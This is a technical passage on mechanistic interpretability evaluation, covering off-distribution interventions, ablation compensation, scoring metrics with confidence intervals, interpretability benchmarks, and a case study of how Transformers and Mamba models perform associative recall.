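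Swapping part of an activation can also create a vector that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose the activations at a site are pairs of numbers that always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping individual numbers will eventually produce a vector outside the region of natural activations unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

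This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, they don't. One unit in it outputs

h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network's natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four.

A common way to test what separates two classes is to add the difference between their average activations, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches its answer to A. But the unit now outputs 0.5 and is the only one producing the answer, so the network reaches A by a route it never uses on natural inputs.

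Grant and colleagues propose that training a learned alignment map should also pull each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended variable values. On a synthetic task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with nearly identical accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk that the intervention works through a hidden route but doesn't eliminate it.

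Distance from natural activations may not even be a good warning sign of a misleading intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes in four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. By turning a route off and checking whether the answer flipped, they could tell exactly which interventions had succeeded through it. On a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance detected these cases worse than chance, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This happened because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

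Liu and Chen got better results by examining the intervention's effects on later neurons. After each intervention, they limited every later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This measure scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

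They then applied the downstream test to the same models without planted routes. At most 0.8% of successful interventions by standard methods depended on out-of-range activity, and for swaps of whole activations the figure was 0.0%. This is only partly reassuring because the same test had detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual.

On this evidence, swapping a whole activation between two closely matched inputs is least risky. Evaluators who learn a subspace should also check downstream activity, which they can do during training. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised maps that caused unnatural downstream activity. In models with planted routes that affected individual neurons, the share of successes that depended mainly on those routes fell with the penalty from at least 98.5% to less than 5% on the pronoun task. The overall success rate fell from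 94–98% to 87–89%.

### Components that compensate for an ablated one

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model responds to it. When McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, they found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts. We'd expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

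Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late perceptron layers, which ordinarily reduce the score of the leading answer, also reduced it less. At middle layers, the two responses together compensated for about 70% of the loss from the ablation. An earlier explanation was that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

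Rushing and Nanda found that models compensate for the ablation of individual heads too, and on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They estimate that normalisation alone may account for about 30% of this compensation. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a measured effect.

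Compensation can make an important group of components look almost irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing three name movers from GPT-2 small changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

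Ablating components in groups would address this, but the number of possible groups doubles with every component added. Gong and colleagues start from a group the evaluator already considers important. For each remaining head, they measure the effect of ablating it with that group intact and again with the group removed. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows, so heads that matter only when the group is gone rank high.

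This method identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is again chance. The best method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The method still requires the evaluator to find the main group first.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in these cases the later components were already counteracting the earlier ones, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that a backup switches on when another component fails. The researchers varied the dose of the intervention on a few key neurons in four models and measured how the contributions of later components changed. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components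 followed a roughly straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the key neurons' signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between.

That is good evidence against a switch in their true-or-false task, although they studied only one task and one answer position. Results on the name task are more mixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three supposed backup heads whose effect was about the same whether or not the name movers were present, but the effect of another grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. The heads that researchers have grouped as backups may do several different things.

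Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. This matters when comparing models, because compensation can change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover head while training a model further on the name task, and found that compensation for ablating it increased. The effect of ablating a head could therefore shrink between two versions of a model even if the head's own contribution stayed the same. An evaluator should also measure the head's direct effect and ablate it together with its likely backups before concluding that the later version relies on it less.

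## Scoring the result and calibrating the score

Each altered run gives a new set of probabilities for the next token, and the evaluator has to summarise hundreds of these sets in one number. The common scores can rank the same two results in opposite orders, so which one to use depends on the claim being tested. Figures in the worked examples below are invented unless they have a source.

### Restored likelihood and normalised recovery

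Restored likelihood is the probability a model gives the correct answer when it runs on a corrupted input with one activation copied from its run on the original input. Suppose a model gives the correct value in a recall list a probability of 0.98, and changing the key lowers this to 0.06. Restoring the original activation at the value's position then raises the probability to 0.95, which is the restored likelihood.

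Normalised recovery is the share of the loss that the restoration reverses:

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

= (0.95 − 0.06) / (0.98 − 0.06) = 0.97

The two scores agree here because the model was almost certain of the answer to begin with. They disagree about these two models:

| | Original | Corrupted | Restored likelihood | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
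| Model B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model A has the higher restored likelihood only because it is better at the task. In model B, restoring the site returns the right answer to the full probability it had in the uncorrupted run, so recovery is the better score for judging whether the answer depends on that site. Restored likelihood is also hard to interpret without the corrupted run's probability, because a model that can't find the key may pick one of the four listed values at random, which gives the right one a probability of 0.25 before we restore anything.

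Recovery becomes unstable when the corruption does little damage. If the original probability is 0.50 and the corrupted one 0.48, a restored probability of 0.52 gives a recovery of 2, and 0.46 gives −1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) limits each recovery to the range from 0 to 1 so that a few pairs with extreme values can't dominate the average. But this can make a useless site look useful, since recoveries of −1 and 1 average 0 before the limit and 0.5 after it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing the average gain from restoration by the average loss from corruption, with both averages taken over all pairs.

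### Log odds-ratio and interchange intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention often has two answers of interest, the base input's and the source input's. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, used pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". They measured how far an intervention moved the model from one answer to the other:

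log odds-ratio = ln [ (P(base answer) / P(source answer) before) × (P(source answer) / P(base answer) after) ]

Suppose "is" and "are" have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 before the swap, and 0.20 and 0.70 after it. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the swap is 18, and the ratio of "are" to "is" after it is 3.5. Their product is 63, and the natural log of that product, the log odds-ratio, is 4.14. A value of 0 means the swap didn't change the relative odds.

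Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) ignores the probabilities and counts outputs:

IIA = swaps after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps

The following swaps show how the two can disagree, if the algorithm predicts "are" each time.

| "is" and "are" before | "is" and "are" after | Log odds-ratio | Success for IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.20 and 0.70 | 4.14 | Yes |
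| 0.99 and 0.0001 | 0.90 and 0.05 | 6.31 | No, the model still answers "is" |
| 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.002 and 0.007 | 4.14 | No, the model now prefers some other word |

The log odds-ratio is useful for finding sites with a small influence, since it can detect effects that don't change the answer. IIA is a stricter test of a stated algorithm, particularly when the algorithm predicts an answer that neither input would produce. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, give the example of a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47. If a site stores the carried 1, replacing its activation with the one from the source input should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. A score that only compared 42 with 77 would not detect this change.

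How to interpret an IIA of 0.5 depends on the pairs. If the algorithm predicts no change for half of them, a swap that does nothing scores 0.5. One MIB task has roughly this balance. It tests whether a method can change, for example, the country a model assigns to a city without changing the continent or language, and only half the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets. The best of MIB's baseline methods averaged 57% for the country attribute in Gemma-2, a model with two billion weights, which is not much better than a swap that does nothing.

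Mueller and colleagues also drop every pair for which the model gets the base or source input wrong, as Ahmad and colleagues did with true and false statements. A model with 30% accuracy could therefore have an IIA of 100%, so an evaluator should report the accuracy and the number of pairs left alongside the IIA.

### Faithfulness of a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly does the work for a task. To test one, researchers keep the circuit, replace everything outside it, and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Mueller and colleagues use the margin between two answers' logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities:

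faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with everything replaced) / (full model's margin − margin with everything replaced)

If the full model has a margin of 4, the circuit has 2.5, and replacing everything gives −2, faithfulness is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. This has the same form as normalised recovery, applied to a whole circuit. A circuit can be faithful even if restoring any one of its parts does almost nothing, as happened with the heads that detect a repeated name in GPT-2 small.

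Faithfulness can exceed 1, because most models contain components that lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit without them does better than the full model. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores. Both are calculated across many circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best.

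Suppose one method finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size, and another finds circuits with 0.9. The first method has the better CPR, about 1.5 versus 0.9, but the second has the better CMD, about 0.1 versus 0.5, since lower is better for CMD. CMD is more relevant to mechanistic evaluation because the aim is to learn how the model reaches its answers, including which parts make them worse.

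### Sampling error

Evaluators can only test some of the inputs they care about, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a score that lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple 95% interval after n independent tests:

average ± √( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n) )

The margin of error for IIA is about ±0.17 with 64 inputs and ±0.08 with 320. Halving it takes four times as many inputs, and reaching ±0.01 would require more than 18,000. If two models have IIAs of 0.80 and 0.70 on 64 inputs each, their intervals run from 0.63 to 0.97 and from 0.53 to 0.87, so the results are weak evidence that the models differ.

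The formula assumes that n is fixed in advance and that the inputs are drawn independently. A thousand prompts made from three sentence templates may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent prompts. The formula also doesn't apply to the log odds-ratio unless we impose an upper limit, because the log odds-ratio has none. The interval applies to one trained model and doesn't measure how much the score would vary if developers trained the model again.

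If we search for the best site by testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on 64 inputs and report the highest score, that score is probably partly due to luck. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error rate of 5% by 144, which widens each confidence interval from ±0.17 to ±0.26.

The variation between inputs may also be informative. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, one input at a time, and found that a connection's effect varied widely between inputs. An average effect of 0.5 could mean that a component has an effect of 0.5 on every input, or an effect of 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. These are different mechanisms, so evaluators should look at the spread as well as the average.

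Méloux and colleagues also tested whether the search finds similar circuits when the sample changes. They resampled a dataset 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50, for example, have an overlap of 0.33. They report that small changes to the inputs or search settings produced very different circuits. This variation would not show up in a narrow interval around one circuit's faithfulness.

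### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee proposes a procedure for computing reliable intervals for any of these scores that has an upper and a lower limit. The evaluator first specifies a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The score is an average over both, and the resulting claim applies only to those distributions.

A score should be reported with the details of the interventions used, because changing them can change the result. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping only the 256 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose activations varied the most. The test swapped a random selection of these units between two images and checked whether the original and simplified networks still agreed on the digit. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance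 was 50%.

Evaluators tend to check results as they come in and stop once these seem clear. An ordinary 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true average at one planned sample size, but someone who checks after every ten inputs has many chances to stop when the interval happens to miss it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals with at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true average, however often the evaluator checks.

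One way to build these intervals is to divide the 5% error probability among all possible stopping points, giving smaller and smaller shares to later ones. By Asiaee's formula, this widens the interval for 64 inputs from ±0.17 to ±0.31, and the one for 320 inputs from ±0.08 to ±0.16.

A more efficient method uses an imaginary gambler. For each possible value m of the true average, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After a bet of size λ and a score of s,

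new money = old money × (1 + λ(s − m))

If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So we reject any m for which the money reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval. For example, if every score is 1 and the gambler bets 0.5 each time, the money for m = 0.90 grows by 5% per test and passes 20 after 62 tests. We then conclude that the true average is above 0.90. The method needs fewer tests when scores vary little, because the gambler keeps winning the same bet.

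Asiaee reports that betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. For a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, whose average recovery on the name task was 0.972, betting took 102 inputs to show that recovery was at least 0.90, while the simpler sequence took 1,875. This comparison somewhat favors betting because the simpler sequence is unusually inefficient. A Hoeffding interval with a planned sample size would have needed about 356 inputs, but planning that size would have required knowing roughly what the result would be. Betting needs fewer inputs than this and also permits early stopping.

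Betting also helps when comparing two explanations on the same inputs. In the digit experiment, two ways of simplifying the network differed by 0.033. The simpler sequence gave an interval of ±0.067 around this difference, which includes zero. Betting narrowed the interval to ±0.016, enough to exclude zero.

The procedure also lets evaluators concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Each result is then weighted by its probability under the named distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling, so the average still applies to the original claim. In Asiaee's experiments, sampling that adapted to past failures needed more tests than plain random sampling. Showing that a poor simplification fell below a threshold took a median of 118 tests with adaptive sampling and 88 with random sampling. Showing that a good one passed took 3,800 and 1,217, respectively. Targeted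 sampling is probably worth using to collect examples of failure, and random sampling to establish the score.

None of this shows whether a high score means that the model uses the intended mechanism. In the name task, circuits with three to 13 heads all had recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. Although the intervals were narrow, recovery hardly distinguished the smallest circuit from one more than four times its size. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses how precisely we can estimate a score, not whether the score captures the causal structure we care about.

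### Programs compiled into Transformers

We can learn what a high or low score means by applying the method to models whose mechanism we already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible with a compiler that converts short programs into Transformer weights without training.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, a perceptron layer writes a 1 at each position where the token is "x" and a 0 at every other position, and an attention layer then averages these numbers. Because each variable has its own reserved place in the activation, we know what any intervention should do. For example, the final output on the input "x a c x" is 0.5. If we replace the 1 at the first position with the 0 from a source input that starts with "a", the output should fall to 0.25. A method fails if it doesn't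 locate this variable in its reserved place.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share the same space, so Lindner and colleagues describe a test on compiled models as a minimum bar and not a full validation. They also tried to make the models more realistic by training them to represent their variables in fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" tokens went from 14 dimensions to six without performing worse.

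For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same activations as the compiled model's, even though it had been trained to match them layer by layer. The compiled model stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. The program could therefore no longer be treated as an exact description of the compressed model.

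### Trained models with a built-in circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 Transformers, each trained by gradient descent to contain a circuit chosen in advance. The training method builds on interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure*. That technique makes matching swaps in an algorithm and a network during training, and penalises the network when its output differs from the algorithm's.

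This turned out to be insufficient. The networks reached an IIA of 100%, yet components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and a network adds up three units:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

We claim that A determines the output. With x = 1 in the base and x = 4 in the source, swapping A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts, and the same is true for every other pair. But if we swap only B, which should be irrelevant, the output changes from 5 to 8. IIA doesn't measure this effect because it only involves swaps at sites that correspond to variables in the algorithm.

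Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped a component outside the circuit. They trained their main models until both ordinary IIA and this stricter version reached 100%. An evaluator can use the same check on any model, and it seems worth doing routinely. If a particular site performs the computation as claimed, swaps at other sites should leave the output unchanged, unless those sites are on the path to or from it.

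The models still aren't perfect standards. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activations with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced the activations with zero, some components outside it mattered too. They note that this could mean that the circuits are not entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable here too.

They then used 16 of the models to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so random ranking would score 0.5. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. The two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on a few tasks.

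Attribution patching, a much faster method, did badly in its basic form. It doesn't actually perform the swaps. Instead it estimates the effect of each one from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (source activation − base activation)

A version that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs did about as well as ACDC. The gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because of how the researchers trained them, so the basic method may do better on ordinary models. Any artificial test model may have unusual properties like this that affect the results. Gupta and colleagues also stress that their models are very small and perform one task each. They suggest that a method that fails on these models is unlikely to succeed on a large language model, but success is less informative.

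### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB tests methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with eight billion weights. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the facts about cities. In the first of its two tracks, researchers submit circuits, and MIB scores them by CPR and CMD. In the second, they submit a site and an alignment map for a variable such as the carried 1, and MIB scores these mostly by IIA.

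In the first track, attribution patching with averaged gradients did best overall. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Surprisingly, performing every swap was not reliably better than estimating the effects. It gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in the half-billion-weight Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the exact method is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

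They also trained a model with a built-in circuit for the name task, in the style of InterpBench. On that model, the exact method scored 0.28 at identifying the true connections, worse than the random ranking's 0.44, while the best estimate scored 0.81. The exact method had found an almost perfectly faithful circuit in another model, so its failure here is a good reason to calibrate on known circuits as well as measure faithfulness.

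In the second track, distributed alignment search performed best overall, as expected, since it is the only baseline that learns its map from the hypothesised algorithm. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, were generally no better than the model's individual neurons. For the variable storing the correct choice's position in a multiple-choice question, the average IIA in Gemma-2 was 79% for distributed alignment search, 56% for selected neurons and 48% for selected autoencoder features.

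Researchers have since submitted new methods to a competition built on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method for finding circuits was a clear winner. Combining the estimates of several methods gave the strongest CPRs. Another team discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others, and got especially good CMDs on most tasks. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, this method's CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for basic attribution patching.

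In the second track, one team extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. On the facts about cities in Llama-3.1, the simpler of its two methods raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. It made no real difference on the carried 1 (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that aren't in the model, so these gains need further checks.

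CausalGym has one such check. It compared seven ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that controls a grammatical choice, using the Pythia family of models. In the largest, with 6.9 billion weights, distributed alignment search averaged a log odds-ratio of 9.95, and a simple probe averaged 3.42. It then replaced the sensible answers with arbitrary ones, so that a swap had to make the model output, for instance, "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". No grammatical mechanism connects these words to the sentences, so success on this task reflects the power of the method.

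When Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on this control task, the order reversed, and the probe scored 3.79 against 2.48 for distributed alignment search. The probe scored higher in every model with at least 160 million weights. Much of the apparent advantage of distributed alignment search came from its ability to produce whatever output it was trained to produce, which it can do to some extent even in untrained models.

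### Grading the method or grading the model

The benchmarks above compare methods on the same models, whereas a mechanistic evaluation compares models using the same method. Both may report an IIA, but a figure from one setting can't simply be used in the other. A low IIA counts against the method only if we know that the model contains the variable. To count it against the model, we need to know that the method would have found the variable if it were there.

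Distributed alignment search for the carried 1 averaged 52% in Llama-3.1 and 31% in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. These models may not carry the one when they add, or they may store the carry in a form that a linear map can't isolate. The difference between the models is also hard to interpret, because the test may simply suit one model better. Mueller and colleagues think the gap probably arises because Llama-3.1 treats a number such as 47 as a single token, whereas Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

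The way a benchmark combines results can also be wrong for grading models. MIB reports both the average IIA over all layers and the IIA at the best layer. The average is reasonable for grading a method, since a good method should find a variable wherever it exists. But it would penalise a model for computing a variable in one layer and using it in the next, even though that is no worse than keeping the variable for twenty layers. The IIA at the best layer is usually more relevant for grading models, as long as the evaluator chooses that layer on one set of inputs and scores it on another.

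To compare two models fairly, an evaluator needs to use the same kinds of input pairs, range of sites, type of map and amount of map training for both. Reference scores also help, both from models that have the mechanism and from models that solve the task differently, ideally with the same architectures as the models under test. Suppose a method gives an average IIA of 0.95 on the first group and 0.30 on the second. If a new model scores 0.60 on 320 inputs, its interval runs from 0.52 to 0.68 and includes neither reference score. Testing more inputs would only narrow the interval. Checking which pairs succeeded would be more useful, because the model may use the mechanism for some inputs and not others, as GPT-2 small seemed to do with logical expressions.

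## A full example: how Transformers and state space models recall a value

Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures on associative recall. They corrupted the key in each test input, then looked for the position where restoring one activation recovered the answer. They first published the work in May 2025 and last revised it in January 2026. In the revision, they changed their conclusion about Mamba, one of the better models at the task, because they had found a way to intervene inside its layers.

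### Seven architectures and one task

Each input lists 32 key-value pairs, followed by a divider and one queried key. The keys and values come from separate vocabularies with 8,192 tokens in total, so each token is recognizable as a key or a value without context. The researchers used 100,032 training examples and 320 examples in each test set. Because the pairs are random and can't be predicted, the researchers scored only the prediction at the query during training.

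The main models have two layers, and the architectures differ mostly in how a layer moves information between positions. The Transformer, which the researchers label Attention, uses ordinary attention in both layers. Based uses a short convolution in its first layer and linear attention in its second. The convolution mixes each token with the few before it. Linear attention leaves out the step that converts match scores into weights adding up to one, so it can accumulate information from every token so far in one fixed-size array.

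Mamba has a short convolution too, but inside each layer, just before the state. DeltaNet also has a memory of fixed size and writes to it in a different way. As *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) explains, Mamba adds its input directly to the state, while models of DeltaNet's type add a correction that depends on the key:

correction = step size × (new value − value the memory currently returns for this key)

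If the memory already returns the right value, the correction is zero. The other three architectures, H3, Hyena and BaseConv, use convolutions or simpler state space layers.

For each architecture, Arora and colleagues trained models whose activations had 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 numbers. They tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and kept the best model of each size, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can decide whether a model learns the task at all. One such experiment involved about 200 models.

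### Where the answer comes back

After corrupting the key, the researchers restored the original activation entering the second layer at the position of the key, the value or the query. As before, recovery at the value indicates induction, recovery at the query indicates direct retrieval in the first layer, and recovery at the key indicates direct retrieval in the second. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the 256-dimensional models.

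| Architecture | Original input | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

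Attention and Based recover completely at the value and hardly at all elsewhere. Mamba and DeltaNet recover almost completely at the query. Ranked by their outputs, the four models descend smoothly from 100% to 84.8%, and you can't tell from this ranking that the second and third work differently.

Hyena's mechanism is just as clear as Mamba's, although it usually gets the answer wrong. Its limited ability to recall the answer disappears when the key is corrupted and returns in full when the query is restored. BaseConv gives the right value a probability somewhat above the 3.1% expected from picking one of the 32 listed values at random, but corrupting the key barely changes that probability, so there is almost no key-dependent recall to restore. Normalised recovery would be 0.43 at the key, 0.71 at the value and 0.57 at the query, which would suggest that the mechanism is spread over all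 three positions, but the actual gains are half a percentage point or less. H3 has the same problem. This is a good example of why Arora and colleagues still want accuracy reported alongside the mechanistic result.

Model size also matters. The best Mamba model with 32 dimensions gave the right answer a probability of 74.4%. Restoring the query brought back only 3.4%, but restoring the key brought back 70.9%, so retrieval happened in this model's second layer. Mamba can evidently learn to retrieve in either layer, so the table describes particular trained models better than architectures.

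### Retraining with a single layer

If Mamba does the whole task in one layer, it shouldn't need a second. To check this, Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions of the models. With 256 dimensions, one-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, or 308 correct answers against 292 on 320 test examples. Hyena also did slightly better with one layer, 31.56% against 29.69%. Attention failed, as we would expect if it relies on two-layer induction. One-layer Based also failed, but this is less informative because a single layer of Based is only a short convolution and can't reach most of the list.

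The check uses only accuracy to test a prediction that follows from the interventions. If Mamba had needed a second layer, that would have been hard to reconcile with recovery at the query. The check doesn't show which layer the two-layer models used, because the one-layer models have different weights.

In three-layer models, the researchers restored what each layer wrote at the query. Mamba and Hyena still mostly retrieved in the first layer, though some Mamba models retrieved in the third. Attention and Based mostly retrieved in the second layer.

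More evidence about Attention came from a mistake. The researchers had given every architecture position embeddings (vectors that encode each token's place in the text), although only Attention was supposed to have them. They then trained models with and without the embeddings. Attention's recall accuracy was 100% with them and 5.62% without. This makes sense if Attention depends on induction, because the first layer has to find the token immediately before each value, and attention has no built-in way to track order. State space models process tokens in order anyway, and they generally did worse with the embeddings.

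### Short convolutions

A short convolution computes a weighted sum of the current vector and a few earlier ones. With a kernel size of 4, Mamba's default,

output at position t = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + w₂x(t − 2) + w₃x(t − 3)

where x(t) is the vector at position t. Training sets the weights, which are the same at every position. With a kernel size of 1, the output depends only on the current token, so the convolution moves no information at all. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, has proposed adding similar sums to Transformers and state space models alike, under the name Canon layers.

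Arora and colleagues suspected that the short convolutions in Based and Mamba joined keys to values. They trained Mamba with kernel sizes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and with no convolution. Accuracy rose abruptly between kernel sizes 1 and 2, and Mamba didn't learn the task without a convolution. A kernel size of 2 is the smallest that lets information about the key reach the value beside it. Based's accuracy also fell to nearly zero when they replaced its short convolution with one spanning the whole text.

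Mamba seemed to need a component that carries information from a key to its neighbours, yet restoring the second layer's input at the value never helped, whatever the kernel size. Restoring it at the key or the query recovered the answer, so any joining of key and value had to happen within a single layer, either the first or the second.

### Inside Mamba's layer

The researchers couldn't intervene there at first, because Mamba usually runs on code that performs the whole layer as one optimised operation, and the tools for replacing activations can't access its intermediate values. An earlier version of the paper lists this as a limitation. For the revision, Arora and colleagues loaded their trained weights into a plain PyTorch version of Mamba, confirmed that it performed the same without interventions, and then intervened on the output of the short convolution.

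They corrupted the key as before, restored the convolution's output at one position, and averaged the results over 64 inputs. They expected the value to be the important position, as it is in Attention. The convolution carried the key's information to the value in only one model. That model had 32 dimensions and did this in its second layer, so it is probably the one that retrieved late in the earlier test. In nine others, the information went to the position of the next key.

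That position is less odd than it sounds. In the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the key after C is F. With a kernel size of 4, the convolution's output at F combines F, 3, C and 2, so it contains both C and the value that belongs to it. The layer can then write the two to its state together. For the last pair in a list, the divider can serve in place of a next key.

With a kernel size of 2, the output at F would combine only F and 3, so a layer that joins C to 3 would have to do so at the 3. Mamba learned the task with that kernel too, so joining the pair at the next key is probably convenient but not essential. The test still had to include that position, because if the researchers had restored the convolution's output only at the key, value and query, they would have missed the joined pair in nine of these ten models.

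### How one layer can join and retrieve

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues reached a similar explanation with a different method in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026). They removed parts of a one-layer Mamba until little remained except a convolution with a kernel size of 2 and a simple state update, then worked out how such a model could solve recall.

The convolution gives each position two tokens, its own and the one before. The layer treats the earlier token as a key and the current one as a value, multiplies their vectors to form a small table, and adds this table to the state. When the query arrives, the layer multiplies the state by the query's vector:

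output = sum over positions t of [token at t × match between token at t − 1 and the query]

If the query is C and different tokens don't match at all, every term is zero except the one where the preceding token is C. The token at that position is 3, so the output is 3.

Different tokens have no match only if each has its own dimension. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so every other pair in the list adds a small error. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which stores items in less space than a separate slot for every possible item would take.

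They tested the account on a trained version of the simplified model by multiplying its weight matrices to see which tokens could affect which. As the account predicts, the query interacted almost only with the preceding token at each stored position, and the output came almost only from the current token. This evidence from the weights complements the evidence that Arora and colleagues got by swapping activations.

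The account also predicts how often recall should succeed. For a list of F pairs, a vocabulary of V tokens, an embedding with D dimensions and a state size of N, the probability is roughly

Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

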